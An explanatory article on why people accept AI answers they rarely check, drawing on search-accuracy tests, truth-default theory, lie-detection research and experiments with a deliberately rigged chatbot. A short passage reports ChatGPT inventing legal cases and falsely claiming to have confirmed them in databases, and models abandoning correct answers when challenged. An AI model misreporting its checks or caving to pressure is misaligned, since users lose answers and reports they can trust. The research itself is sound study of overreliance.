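# How people rely on AI answers they barely check

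## What it means to rely on an AI answer

Relying on an AI answer means believing it or acting on it. For example, someone might ask a chatbot what year a museum opened, then repeat the date to a friend or put it in an essay. Researchers were measuring how people rely on automated systems by the early 1990s, but those systems mostly did one job each, while a chatbot answers questions on almost any subject in ordinary sentences. Since 2024, Google has placed an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, at the top of many search pages, so many people now read AI answers without seeking them out.

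Most of these answers are right. The startup Oumi ran 4,326 test searches in February 2026 and found Google's AI Overviews accurate 91% of the time, up from 85% the previous October, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Google objected that the test questions, taken from an OpenAI benchmark, contain errors and don't resemble what people search for. The 91% is therefore only a rough guide, and accuracy will vary with the kind of question.

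*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) matched a panel's browsing records to search pages collected in April 2025. It found that just 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source the overview cited. Readers also clicked on ordinary search results less often, on 8% of visits compared with 15% for pages without an overview. The 1% covers only the first three links in each overview, and some readers who didn't click will have known the answer already, so it doesn't measure gullibility. Still, most people who judge an AI Overview apparently do so from the overview alone.

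### Reliance and trust

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, stresses the difference because people can have one without the other. A person can have a low opinion of a system and still use its output because the job requires it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds more everyday reasons, such as saving time or reducing work. Someone may also think highly of a chatbot and still look up everything that matters. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor measure of how many wrong answers a person accepts.

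Reliance is hard to identify from behaviour alone. If a user already believed that the museum opened in 1986, and the chatbot gives 1986, the user's agreement is not evidence that they relied on the chatbot. That is why 20 of the 22 experiments in the review had participants answer first, see the AI's advice, and then decide whether to change their minds. Outside the laboratory, people often ask because they don't know the answer, and then accepting the chatbot's answer is nearly the same as relying on it.

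### A thousand answers

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 factual questions for one user. It gets 900 right and 100 wrong, which is close to Oumi's figure for AI Overviews. The user doesn't know any of the answers beforehand and opens few sources. For simplicity, each answer is either right or wrong, and the user either accepts or rejects it.

That leaves four possible outcomes. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, sets them out in a similar grid. The counts below are illustrative and assume that the user accepts 95% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

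| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | Correct reliance: 855 | Underreliance: 45 | 900 |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance: 80 | Correct rejection: 20 | 100 |

Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer. Underreliance is rejecting a correct one.

This user asks 1,000 questions, gets 100 wrong answers and accepts 80 of them. That is 80% of the wrong answers but only 8% of all the answers, and the 8% figure makes the user look like a fairly careful reader.

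The overall figure is low because the assistant seldom errs. If the user had accepted every answer, they would have ended up with 100 false beliefs, only 20 more than they did. The user caught those 20 errors but also rejected 45 correct answers, so most of the rejections were mistakes. When users tell right from wrong this poorly, the truth of what they accept depends mainly on the system's accuracy. The user would have trouble noticing any of this, because an accepted error feels like any other answer until something contradicts it.

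The usual definition of appropriate reliance is accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, which in the example would mean 900 acceptances and 100 rejections. Raees and Papangelis also require the user to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts every answer from a very accurate system will do well, but they regard this as mere compliance.

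There is a reasonable objection to grading reliance by outcome. Passi and colleagues quote a case from the researchers Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time at a task and an AI system is right 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure would be sensible to follow the system, but grading by outcome would still count their reliance as inappropriate on the one occasion in 100,000 when the system is wrong. Fok and Weld propose grading the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate whenever the system can be expected to do better than the user.

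Grading a user's strategy can give a very different verdict from grading the outcome of each answer. Suppose the AI gets 900 of the thousand answers right and the user would get 600 right unaided. Accepting everything is better than working unaided, so a grader of strategies would approve of every acceptance, while a grader of outcomes would count the 100 wrong ones as overreliance. The outcome labels are better for measurement because they record what happened to each answer without judging whether the user acted reasonably. A person can therefore overrely on a particular answer while following a good strategy.

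The grid also oversimplifies real answers. A chatbot's reply may run to several paragraphs with one bad sentence, and the reader may take the gist and ignore the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that measuring only whether people accept or reject an answer misses this, and makes little sense for advice about a career or a relationship, where there is no known correct answer. The grid works best for questions with a definite answer that someone could look up.

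### Judging by appearance and checking

Monitoring is any attention a user gives to whether an answer might be wrong, effective or not. The weaker form is judging by appearance, where the user considers the answer's wording and tone, how confident it sounds, and whether it seems plausible. Checking is the stronger form and means consulting evidence outside the answer.

One error in Oumi's test shows what can happen when a reader judges an answer by its appearance. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's AI Overview answered 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The reader sees a believable year in a clear sentence and moves on after a second or two. Judging this way takes little effort, but it misses wrong answers that look fine.

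Magnus (2025) observes in *On trusting chatbots* that a human writer's style is some evidence of knowledge, because people who learn to write like physicists generally learn some physics along the way. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns to produce text that resembles its training text, and it can write expert-sounding prose whether or not the content is true. Yet Passi and colleagues list fluency, length and even the speed of the reply among the things users treat as signs of accuracy.

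Checking the museum's opening date would have taken longer and might not have worked. The overview linked to three pages: a Facebook post by Marley's daughter that didn't mention when the museum opened, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. A careful reader could have opened all three and still not known the date. The answer was in Jamaica's Daily Gleaner, which had reported the opening the day after it happened.

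Cases like this were common in Oumi's February test, where 56% of the correct answers came with links that didn't fully support them, up from 37% in October. At that rate, about 500 of the 900 correct answers in the running example would have inadequate links, and a user who checked one would have to search further or start doubting something true. Even with perfect sources, nine checks in ten would only confirm the answer, and catching all 100 errors would mean checking all 1,000 answers.

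*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots in which participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants were still highly satisfied, even with Qwen, whose references were less accurate. They also often agreed with an answer without having looked at its references.

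Asking a chatbot whether it is sure doesn't count as checking if the only result is more text from the same model. In 2023, a judge fined two lawyers over a court brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. Magnus recounts that it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting. Passi and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which language models apologise when challenged and swap a correct answer for a wrong one.

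### Testimony and calculators

In philosophy, a person forms a belief from testimony whenever someone tells them something and they accept it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. Most knowledge of history, medicine or distant places has to come this way. One argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* is that hardly anyone has the time or resources to confirm enough of what they hear to establish that testimony is generally reliable. People commonly believe what they hear until something makes them doubt it.

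An AI answer reaches the user in much the same form as an answer from a friend. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) compares asking a friend who the 39th president of the United States was with typing the question into ChatGPT. Either way the reply is Jimmy Carter, and the person believes it because the source gave that answer. The person can take the reply at face value because its meaning is already spelled out, whereas a thermometer shows a number that the reader has to interpret, perhaps by rounding it or allowing for the sun on the glass.

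Relying on a chatbot's answer only partly resembles taking a friend's word. Taking a friend's word normally presumes that the friend knows the answer and is sincere, but Magnus argues that a chatbot can be neither knowledgeable nor sincere because it has no beliefs in the usual sense. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) takes up an older distinction between an informant, whose honesty and competence a listener weighs, and a mere source such as a thermometer, which only needs to be well calibrated. Philosophers still dispute whether a chatbot really testifies. For the study of reliance, the resemblance that matters is that people in both cases accept a claim in plain language because of where it came from.

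Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue in *The calculator analogy* that verification is where AI differs from calculators, which people often cite to say that relying on a machine is nothing new. A calculator follows fixed, thoroughly tested rules, so it gives the right result if the user enters the right sum. The errors worth worrying about are in the set-up, which the user controls. Someone splitting a restaurant bill decides which numbers to add and what to divide by, and can go back over those steps if the total looks odd.

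A language model can give a fluent wrong answer even to a well-posed question. Oumi's test included a query about the year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The AI Overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists Ma among its inductees, but stated that there was no record of his induction. The user could have found the mistake only by reading the linked page. Voinea and colleagues describe this work as shifting from the machine's fixed rules to human judgment.

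### Why overreliance counts as a societal harm

Eighty false beliefs, most of them trivial, are a small problem for one person. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the problem grows when many institutions depend on the same systems. Hospitals, banks and public agencies may buy the same AI product, and if staff in all of them accept its output without much scrutiny, one flaw can cause failures in many places at once. Separate human experts make mistakes too, but they are less likely to all make the same one on the same day. (AI errors aren't perfectly uniform either. Google's system can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart.)

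Another harm on their list is homogenisation, a narrowing of what people write and think. In randomised experiments they cite, people writing with a language model's help produced less varied ideas and drifted towards similar phrasing, and the effect persisted after the help ended. This can happen even when every answer is correct, so the four-outcome table doesn't cover it.

It is hard to say how much of this harm has already occurred. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the known cases are often isolated, which they attribute partly to the lack of good ways to measure overreliance on language models. They may well be right, but a lack of measurements isn't evidence that the harm is widespread. For now, the case for a societal harm rests more on reasoning about how such failures would spread than on a count of failures that have already spread.

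## Why people believe by default and rarely spot a lie

Research on why people accept what they hear long predates chatbots, and most of it concerns people lying to one another. Lies are useful to study because the experimenter knows which statements are false and can count how many of them listeners believe. Listeners believe about half of the lies they hear, even when the experimenter has told them to expect some. In ordinary conversation, people seldom consider that a statement might be a lie.

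### Default acceptance and what ends it

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, published truth-default theory in 2014 to explain these findings. In a murder appeal to the Supreme Court of California, the defence lawyer Targow (2020) attached Levine's whole article to *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief* and argued that the jurors had no context in which to doubt a key witness, because she testified before the defence gave its opening statement.

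According to the theory, people presume honesty without thinking about it. Someone who accepts a colleague's excuse for missing a meeting usually hasn't considered that it might be a lie. Levine calls this the truth-default state, and a plainer name is default acceptance.

Levine thinks believing by default serves people well, because most people are honest most of the time and a trusting listener ends up with mostly true beliefs. His 2014 article cites a survey of 1,000 Americans in which the most common number of lies in the past 24 hours was zero, and a few prolific liars told most of the lies. The survey relied on people's own reports of their lying, but surveys in Britain and the Netherlands found the same pattern. Scrutinising every statement would also make conversation and cooperation very slow. Levine argues that societies protect themselves mostly through deterrence. Parents, religions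 and legal systems discourage lying, so listeners can manage without being good at detecting it.

A trigger is an event that makes a listener stop believing by default. Levine's list includes an apparent motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself, a claim that conflicts with something the listener knows, and a warning from a third party.

Suppose Anna tells a co-worker that she missed Monday's meeting because she was at the dentist. The co-worker believes her. On Tuesday, someone mentions seeing Anna at a football match on Monday afternoon. If this trigger is strong enough to cross a threshold, the co-worker becomes suspicious, suspends belief and looks for evidence. Levine sets a separate, higher threshold for concluding that Anna lied. A photograph of her in the stadium might be enough to cross it, while a receipt from the dentist would clear her. If the co-worker finds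 no evidence either way, the suspicion will eventually fade and the co-worker will probably go back to believing her.

A shifty manner makes people suspicious, but that doesn't make it good evidence of lying. Someone telling the truth can seem shifty because they are nervous, while a relaxed liar won't seem shifty at all.

Some direct evidence suggests that people accept statements passively. In experiments by David Clare, people heard true and false statements in conversations or on video. Some were asked to list their thoughts before anyone had mentioned deception, and fewer than 5% of them brought up honesty or lying. They may have had doubts that they didn't write down, but Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, gives an example that doesn't depend on what people report. Psychologists often hire assistants to pose as fellow participants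 in a study, and the real participants almost never suspect them.

Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements true more often than false, regardless of whether they are true. Researchers measure it by asking people to judge statements, and the question itself prompts people to consider deception. Levine therefore expects people to believe even more outside the laboratory than they do in it. Suspicion doesn't remove the bias. Levine recalls in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that participants in his first deception experiment were still truth-biased after the researchers had made them suspicious. Later work found that suspicious people catch more lies but disbelieve more truths, so their overall accuracy changes little.

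The theory concerns honesty rather than accuracy, so someone who sincerely misremembers a date counts as honest. The experiments therefore measure how well people detect deceit and are only indirect evidence of how well they notice mistakes.

### Gilbert's stronger claim

Levine borrowed part of his idea from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who made the more radical claim that a person can't understand a statement without believing it, at least for a moment.

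*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) traces the dispute over default belief to Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought the mind first understands an idea and then decides whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea includes accepting it, and that rejecting it is a further step. Gilbert and colleagues compare Spinoza's version to a library that labels only its fiction, so a new novel looks like a factual book until a librarian has read and labelled it.

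Descartes's and Spinoza's accounts predict the same final verdict unless something interrupts the process. If it is interrupted, Descartes's account predicts that the person will be undecided, while Spinoza's predicts that they will be left believing something false.

To test this, Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students they would be learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. A computer showed them sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each. The Hopi words were made up, so nobody could judge the sentences from prior knowledge. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared. On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as quickly as possible. At the end, the computer asked the students about the sentences.

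| Students' later answers | Without interruption | With interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True sentence, called true | 55% | 58% |
| True sentence, called false | 22% | 17% |
| False sentence, called false | 55% | 35% |
| False sentence, called true | 21% | 33% |

The interruption didn't harm students' memory of true sentences, but it made them more likely to remember false ones as true. When asked about sentences they had never seen, the students called 8% false and only 3% true, so they weren't simply answering "true" whenever they were unsure.

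The evidence is thin, however. Each student saw only two interrupted sentences of each kind, and the rise from 21% to 33% narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The experiment also depended on nonsense words, whereas people usually know something about the subject of a statement and may be able to reject an absurd one at once.

In *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993), participants read crime reports containing false statements, marked as such, and then recommended prison sentences. Some had to search a stream of digits for the number 5 as they read. According to Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, these distracted readers recommended sentences nearly twice as long when the false statements made the crime sound worse as when they excused it. Undistracted readers recommended 7.03 and 6.03 years respectively.

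Psychologists and philosophers have argued about Gilbert's account for decades, as Steinberg notes in an essay on Spinoza's theory of mind. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) treats the experiments as a reason to accept the account, though not a conclusive one.

Levine's theory could be right even if Gilbert's is wrong. Gilbert describes the first moments after someone reads a sentence and predicts that busy or hurried people will believe more falsehoods, while Levine describes what happens over hours or months. Anna's co-worker might have had all Monday afternoon to think about the dentist story and still not have doubted it, because nothing prompted the question. Even if people can understand a sentence without believing it, they could still habitually accept what others tell them.

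### The 54% finding

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 research reports, covering 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 messages, each from a different stranger. The messages usually lasted less than a minute. In most of the studies, half the messages were lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

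On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Truth bias explains the difference, because someone who leans towards believing will get more truths right and miss more lies.

Accuracy varied little across the 292 groups of judges. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but fewer than one in seven exceeded 60%, and small samples explain much of the spread. Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths, so the groups differed mainly in how suspicious they were and much less in how well they could tell a lie from a truth.

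Bond and DePaulo put people's ability to tell lies from truths at about 0.4 standard deviations above chance, a larger effect than roughly 60% of those that social psychologists study. People clearly do better than chance across thousands of judgments, but an advantage of four percentage points gives a listener very little help in deciding whether one particular statement is a lie.

*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, published in 2025, revisits this meta-analysis from the perspective of truth-default theory. It focuses on truth bias, the "veracity effect" (the gap between accuracy for truths and for lies), and the near-universal practice of using equal numbers of each. Because of that practice, the overall accuracy of 54% is the average of 61% for truths and 47% for lies. With more truths than lies, the overall figure would move towards 61%, as a formula by Hee Sun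 Park and Levine predicts. The separate figures are more informative than the 54%, which partly reflects how researchers design their experiments.

### Doubts about laboratory lies

In the meta-analysis, judges were right 53.3% of the time when speakers had a special motive to succeed and 53.4% when they didn't. One objection to laboratory studies is that students who lie because an experimenter asked them to have little to lose, so they may not feel the guilt or fear that would give them away. Graham, in *Deception detection research*, replies that the meta-analysis included serious lies, such as those of murderers.

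Levine also designed an experiment in which students lied for their own reasons. Each student played a trivia game for cash with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. Partway through, the person running the game left the room for a supposed emergency. The partner pointed out that the answers were in a folder and suggested they look. Of 126 students, 30 cheated, and when an interviewer later asked about it, 18 lied and 12 confessed. Seven students who hadn't cheated agreed to record false confessions afterwards.

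Levine showed 27 of the recorded interviews to 127 judges. The judges were right about 56% of the honest denials and 53% of the dishonest ones, although the liars had cheated on a federally funded study and had good reason to fear being caught. They were right about 95% of the genuine confessions but only 12% of the false ones. They apparently believed almost anyone who confessed, which makes sense because people rarely have a reason to admit to something they didn't do. Average accuracy across the four kinds of interview was again 54%.

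People can struggle to spot lies even when they have a reason to try. In an experiment in *Why Don't People Lie More*, students recorded one truthful video and one lying video about a news event. The researchers rewarded the speakers for being convincing and the viewers for judging correctly, but the viewers still did little better than chance. Knowing the speaker doesn't seem to help either. Vrij (2004) found no real support for the idea that people spot lies more easily in friends or lovers than in strangers. Some researchers think that as couples grow closer, they become more confident of catching each other's lies and more inclined to believe each other.

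The psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan objected that averages hide a few people with real talent for spotting lies. She told Science News, in *Lie defectives*, that individuals differ significantly "if you pick your subjects appropriately". Bond and DePaulo disagreed after analysing 142 studies with a method that corrects for measurement error in short tests. The correction is needed because when thousands of people each judge a handful of statements, some will get nearly all of them right by luck.

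Laboratory studies also make people look more vigilant than they are. The judges know that some of the speakers are lying, and their only task is to decide which, whereas people rarely listen to a neighbour that way.

### Faint cues and misleading manners

People around the world have similar ideas about how liars behave. Graham describes a survey of 4,840 people in 75 countries, in which 64% said that liars avoid eye contact and many mentioned nervousness. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) lists such false stereotypes as one of the usual explanations for poor lie detection. The belief about eye contact fits this explanation, since Levine's review of the evidence found that eye contact has no value as a sign of lying.

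Looking for better cues wouldn't help much, because even the best ones are weak. Levine thinks higher vocal pitch and wider pupils may be real signs of deception, but the evidence on pupils comes from only four studies, and the twelve on pitch gave mixed results. Graham compares such cues to height. Men are taller than women on average, but knowing that one of two people is taller doesn't tell you which is a man, and cues to lying are weaker than height is as a cue to sex. Training people to use cues to lying produces modest gains at best.

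People probably miss lies more because the cues are faint than because they believe stereotypes about liars. Levine cites Hartwig and Bond's analysis, which found that people tend to rely more on the cues that do carry some information. People may therefore be better at judging lies than at explaining how they do it. Someone may say they watch the eyes when they are responding to how plausible the story sounds. Correcting people's beliefs about liars would do little to help them spot lies.

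Cues to lying also vary between speakers. Levine found that the same behaviour can be a useful sign in one speaker, useless in another, and misleading in a third. For example, one person may hesitate when lying, another may hesitate all the time, and a third may become more fluent. When researchers average over many speakers, they find only weak cues.

Listeners respond to a speaker's whole manner more than to any single behaviour. Levine identified 11 features that combine to make someone seem honest or dishonest. People usually seem honest if they are confident, friendly and engaged and their explanations sound plausible, but not if they hesitate, fidget and sound uncertain. Listeners largely agree about who seems honest, so they tend to be wrong about the same people.

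Graham recalls two cases from Malcolm Gladwell's book *Talking to Strangers*. Bernie Madoff seemed trustworthy and fooled even professional investigators while running an enormous fraud. Amanda Knox did not seem trustworthy, and she spent more than four years in prison before Italy's highest court cleared her of murder.

Levine suggests that people do better than chance at telling lies from truths because a few people are terrible liars who blush, laugh or can't finish the sentence. One such liar in eight would be enough to produce the figures Bond and DePaulo report. Suppose that judges catch all of the terrible liars and call 61% of all other statements true, regardless of who is speaking. They will then be right about 61% of the truths and will catch 39% of the other liars, which brings the total to about 47% of all lies. This match doesn't prove Levine right, because a slight ability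 to read every liar would produce the same averages, and Levine himself calls the evidence circumstantial.

### How lies come to light

People do discover lies, of course, but usually not by watching the liar. In 2002, Park, Levine and colleagues asked 202 American students to recall a lie that someone had told them and to explain how they had found out. Graham reports their answers:

| How the student discovered the lie | Share |
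|---|---|
| Information from a third party | 32% |
| A combination of methods | 31% |
| Physical evidence | 18% |
| A confession | 14% |
| The liar's behaviour alone | 2% |

The students discovered only 4% of the lies within an hour and another 21% within a day, and many took weeks or months. Just three students said they had caught a lie as it was told, by noticing how the person spoke or behaved.

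These percentages are rough, as Park and colleagues warned, because neither the students nor the lies were a random sample. The method also leaves out every lie the students never discovered, and a student who correctly sensed a lie but never got confirmation might not have counted it. Even so, the students probably did learn the truth mostly from something outside the lie itself. A Spanish study of 22 police officers and 22 other adults by Jaume Masip and Carmen Herrero found much the same. Relying on outside information to discover a lie resembles checking an AI answer instead of judging it by its appearance.

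Masip and Herrero also asked their participants how lies can be detected in general. Participants favoured behavioural cues more than twice as often as other methods, although they had discovered lies in their own lives in other ways. Sánchez and Masip (2020) examined the same mismatch in a replication, *Do people detect deception the way they think they do*. Experience evidently doesn't correct the belief that behaviour reveals lies. One possible reason is that people often never learn of the lies they miss, so they don't find out that watching the speaker failed.

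If outside information exposes lies, people should detect them much better when they can seek it out. Levine and colleagues tested this with another quiz in which students might have cheated for cash. Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, describes their criticism that earlier studies made the person judging a passive observer, whereas real interrogators ask strategic questions. Experts who could question the students freely were right more than 90% of the time.

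Asking questions isn't enough to spot a lie. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine describes a "probing effect", in which observers are more likely to believe a speaker they have seen questioned, but are no more accurate. Badly chosen questions can push accuracy below chance. Good questions draw out answers that the questioner can check against known facts, or encourage the liar to confess.

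Knowing about motives can help just as much. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, told judges what incentive each speaker had to lie, and the judges distinguished lies from truths almost perfectly. People can therefore use such information when they have it. But the researchers designed the incentive to predict lying, so we can't infer from this result how often real incentives are that revealing.

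The 90% and 54% figures are compatible because the experts already knew that cheating was possible, had time to ask about it, and were investigating something with a definite answer. A listener in ordinary conversation usually hasn't begun to wonder whether the speaker is lying.

### Vigilance and informed guessing

By contrast, Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued in 2010 that humans have evolved "epistemic vigilance", a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. Michaelian reconstructs their argument in *The evolution of testimony* as follows. Speakers can often gain by misleading people. If listeners believed everything, they would lose so much that listening would stop being worthwhile, and communication would collapse. It hasn't collapsed, so listeners must have some way of filtering what they hear.

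On this view, people are vigilant about both the source and the content of a statement. They consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. As they interpret the statement, they also recall related beliefs, and they may examine it more closely if it conflicts with those beliefs.

Sperber and colleagues accept that it is hard to detect lies from behaviour, but they don't think this shows much about how vigilant people are. They would prefer research on how people adjust their trust to the situation, the speaker and the topic. They have a point, because someone judging a one-minute video of a stranger knows nothing of the speaker's reputation and little about the subject, so they lack most of the information a vigilant person would use.

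Michaelian replies that the evidence shows people look out for deception, but not that they are good at detecting it. His alternative explanation for why communication survives is that most speakers are honest, so listeners can do well even if they are bad at spotting lies. He allows that deliberate scrutiny works, but it takes effort, so people seldom do it. Some philosophers have used such findings to defend trusting speakers without monitoring them.

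Michaelian limits his argument to dishonesty. He suspects that vigilance about competence also adds little, because other people are generally wrong no more often than the listener, but he doesn't try to prove it. Catching an honest mistake may therefore be easier or harder than catching a lie, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Levine counts a conflict with the listener's knowledge as a trigger, but the listener has to notice the conflict first. Listeners must therefore do some comparing with what they already believe, even while accepting a claim by default. Sperber and colleagues would call that vigilance. The two sides still disagree about how much it catches, which depends on what the listener already knows. Someone who has never heard of Anna's dentist or the football match knows nothing that would conflict with her story.

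The psychologist Chris Street proposes that truth bias is an informed guess. In his account, called ALIED (short for "adaptive lie detector"; Street, 2015), people use whatever information seems most informative. When a speaker's behaviour reveals little, listeners rely on what they know about the context. Most people are honest in most situations, so "true" is the sensible guess.

Levine and Street (2024), in *Lie–truth judgments*, compare their theories and find that they make many of the same predictions. Both theories treat believing others as a reasonable way to cope with the world, but they differ on what happens in the mind. Street argues that belief and disbelief come from the same weighing of evidence, while Levine argues that people can believe without weighing evidence but need a trigger to disbelieve.

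Street's and Levine's theories are hard to test against each other. Street's account implies that people should lean towards disbelief when they expect most speakers to lie. Levine has never found this in his own data, but if someone else did, he could say that the expectation itself triggered suspicion. The trivia-game interviews fit both theories. Judges believed 56% of the honest denials and 47% of the dishonest ones, so truth bias had almost vanished where every speaker had an obvious motive to deny cheating. Street would say that the judges took the context into account, and Levine would say that the motive had ended default acceptance.

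Clare's thought lists seem to fit Levine's view better, because people who were weighing whether to believe a speaker should sometimes have written that down. But people who made that judgment quickly and unconsciously would also have had nothing to write down.

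## How often people accept wrong AI answers

Research on lies applies only partly to AI errors, because a chatbot that gives a wrong date usually isn't lying. A liar may show the strain of hiding the truth. A language model produces a wrong date the same way it produces a right one, with no pause or change of tone, and it has no visible motive to make a user suspicious.

AI answers lack two of the triggers for suspicion on Levine's list, a shifty manner and an apparent motive to lie. An answer can still contradict itself or conflict with something the user knows, and other people can still warn the user about it. But people often ask chatbots about subjects they know little about, so a wrong answer may not conflict with anything they believe.

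*Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies truth-default theory to AI. The essay opens with students who used references that an AI system had made up. Levine regards fact-checking as the best way to catch such errors, but people don't think to do it unless something prompts them. A made-up reference has an author, a title and a year like any other, so a student in a hurry sees no reason to look it up.

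This is an argument rather than an experiment, and it extends a theory beyond its original subject, honesty. People might give a machine more or less benefit of the doubt than they give a colleague.

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) suggests why people might trust AI answers more. Like Magnus, Maynard points out that fluency is evidence of knowledge in a person but not in a language model. Maynard extends the point to helpfulness, which takes effort from a person but almost none from a chatbot, and calls such qualities "honest non-signals" because they are real but are not evidence that the answer is right. People have also learned to discount advertising because they know someone is selling something. A chatbot has no obvious stake in whether the user believes it, so it may not arouse the same suspicion.

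Maynard presents this as a hypothesis and acknowledges that people might learn to be wary of AI, as they did of advertisements. Researchers are still working out how to test it. *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, by Yuan, Allott and Kissine, describes a planned experiment in which 180 people will choose between conflicting answers, one from a human and one from an AI, to see whether the label changes which answer they believe.

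People also have trouble telling a mistaken AI from a deceptive one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to argue for particular answers, some of them wrong, to reasoning questions. One group of students saw it argue for four wrong answers in a row and learned the correct answer each time. Afterwards, they thought it about as likely that the assistant had made honest errors (5.7 on a seven-point scale) as that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9).

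### A rigged assistant

The simplest way to measure how often people accept wrong answers is to plant errors, so that researchers know which answers are wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026) planted errors in the three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which had 1,372 participants in total.

The participants tried to solve seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

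In Study 1, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 had ChatGPT in a window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It gave a short explanation either way. People with ChatGPT could choose whether to use it, and they opened the chat on slightly more than half the puzzles.

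When participants consulted the AI, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. These rates are close to the 95% and 80% in the earlier example of a thousand answers. Participants showed some discernment, rejecting wrong answers nearly three times as often as correct ones.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, counting the puzzles on which they never opened the chat. Having the assistant also made people more confident, with an average self-rating of 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident than those who got fewer.

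Participants who did well on a two-minute intelligence test followed fewer of the wrong answers, while those who said they trusted AI followed more. Maynard speculates that sophisticated thinkers may be more vulnerable to AI than other people, but the intelligence result suggests the opposite. It is an imperfect test of that idea, however, because someone who can solve the puzzle has their own answer to compare with the assistant's. Intelligence may help less with facts that people can't work out for themselves, such as the date a museum opened.

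### Time pressure, money and feedback

Study 2 gave 228 people 30 seconds for each puzzle and let another 257 take as long as they liked. Everyone had the assistant for all but one puzzle. The time limit lowered performance when people worked alone, but correct answers from the assistant more than made up for it. Among participants who used the chat at least twice, those under time pressure solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the assistant was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

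Study 3 tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. For each correct answer, 238 people received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery, and after every puzzle they were told whether they had got it right. Another 212 people received neither rewards nor feedback. Participants with rewards and feedback overrode 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% for those without. They also followed slightly more of the correct answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

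The table shows how often people followed the assistant when they consulted it, and how many puzzles they solved with and without access to it.

| Condition | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers | Solved without AI | Solved with AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% | 38.9% |
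| Study 3, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Study 3, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% | 63.3% |

In Studies 2 and 3, the figures for solving puzzles without AI come from one puzzle per person. Under time pressure, people followed the AI's wrong answers slightly more often than its correct ones, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit made people worse at telling the two apart.

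Even with rewards and feedback, participants followed more than half of the wrong AI answers they consulted. They probably improved partly because they tried harder at the puzzles, since they also solved many more of them without AI. Study 3 combined the rewards and feedback, so it can't show how much each contributed.

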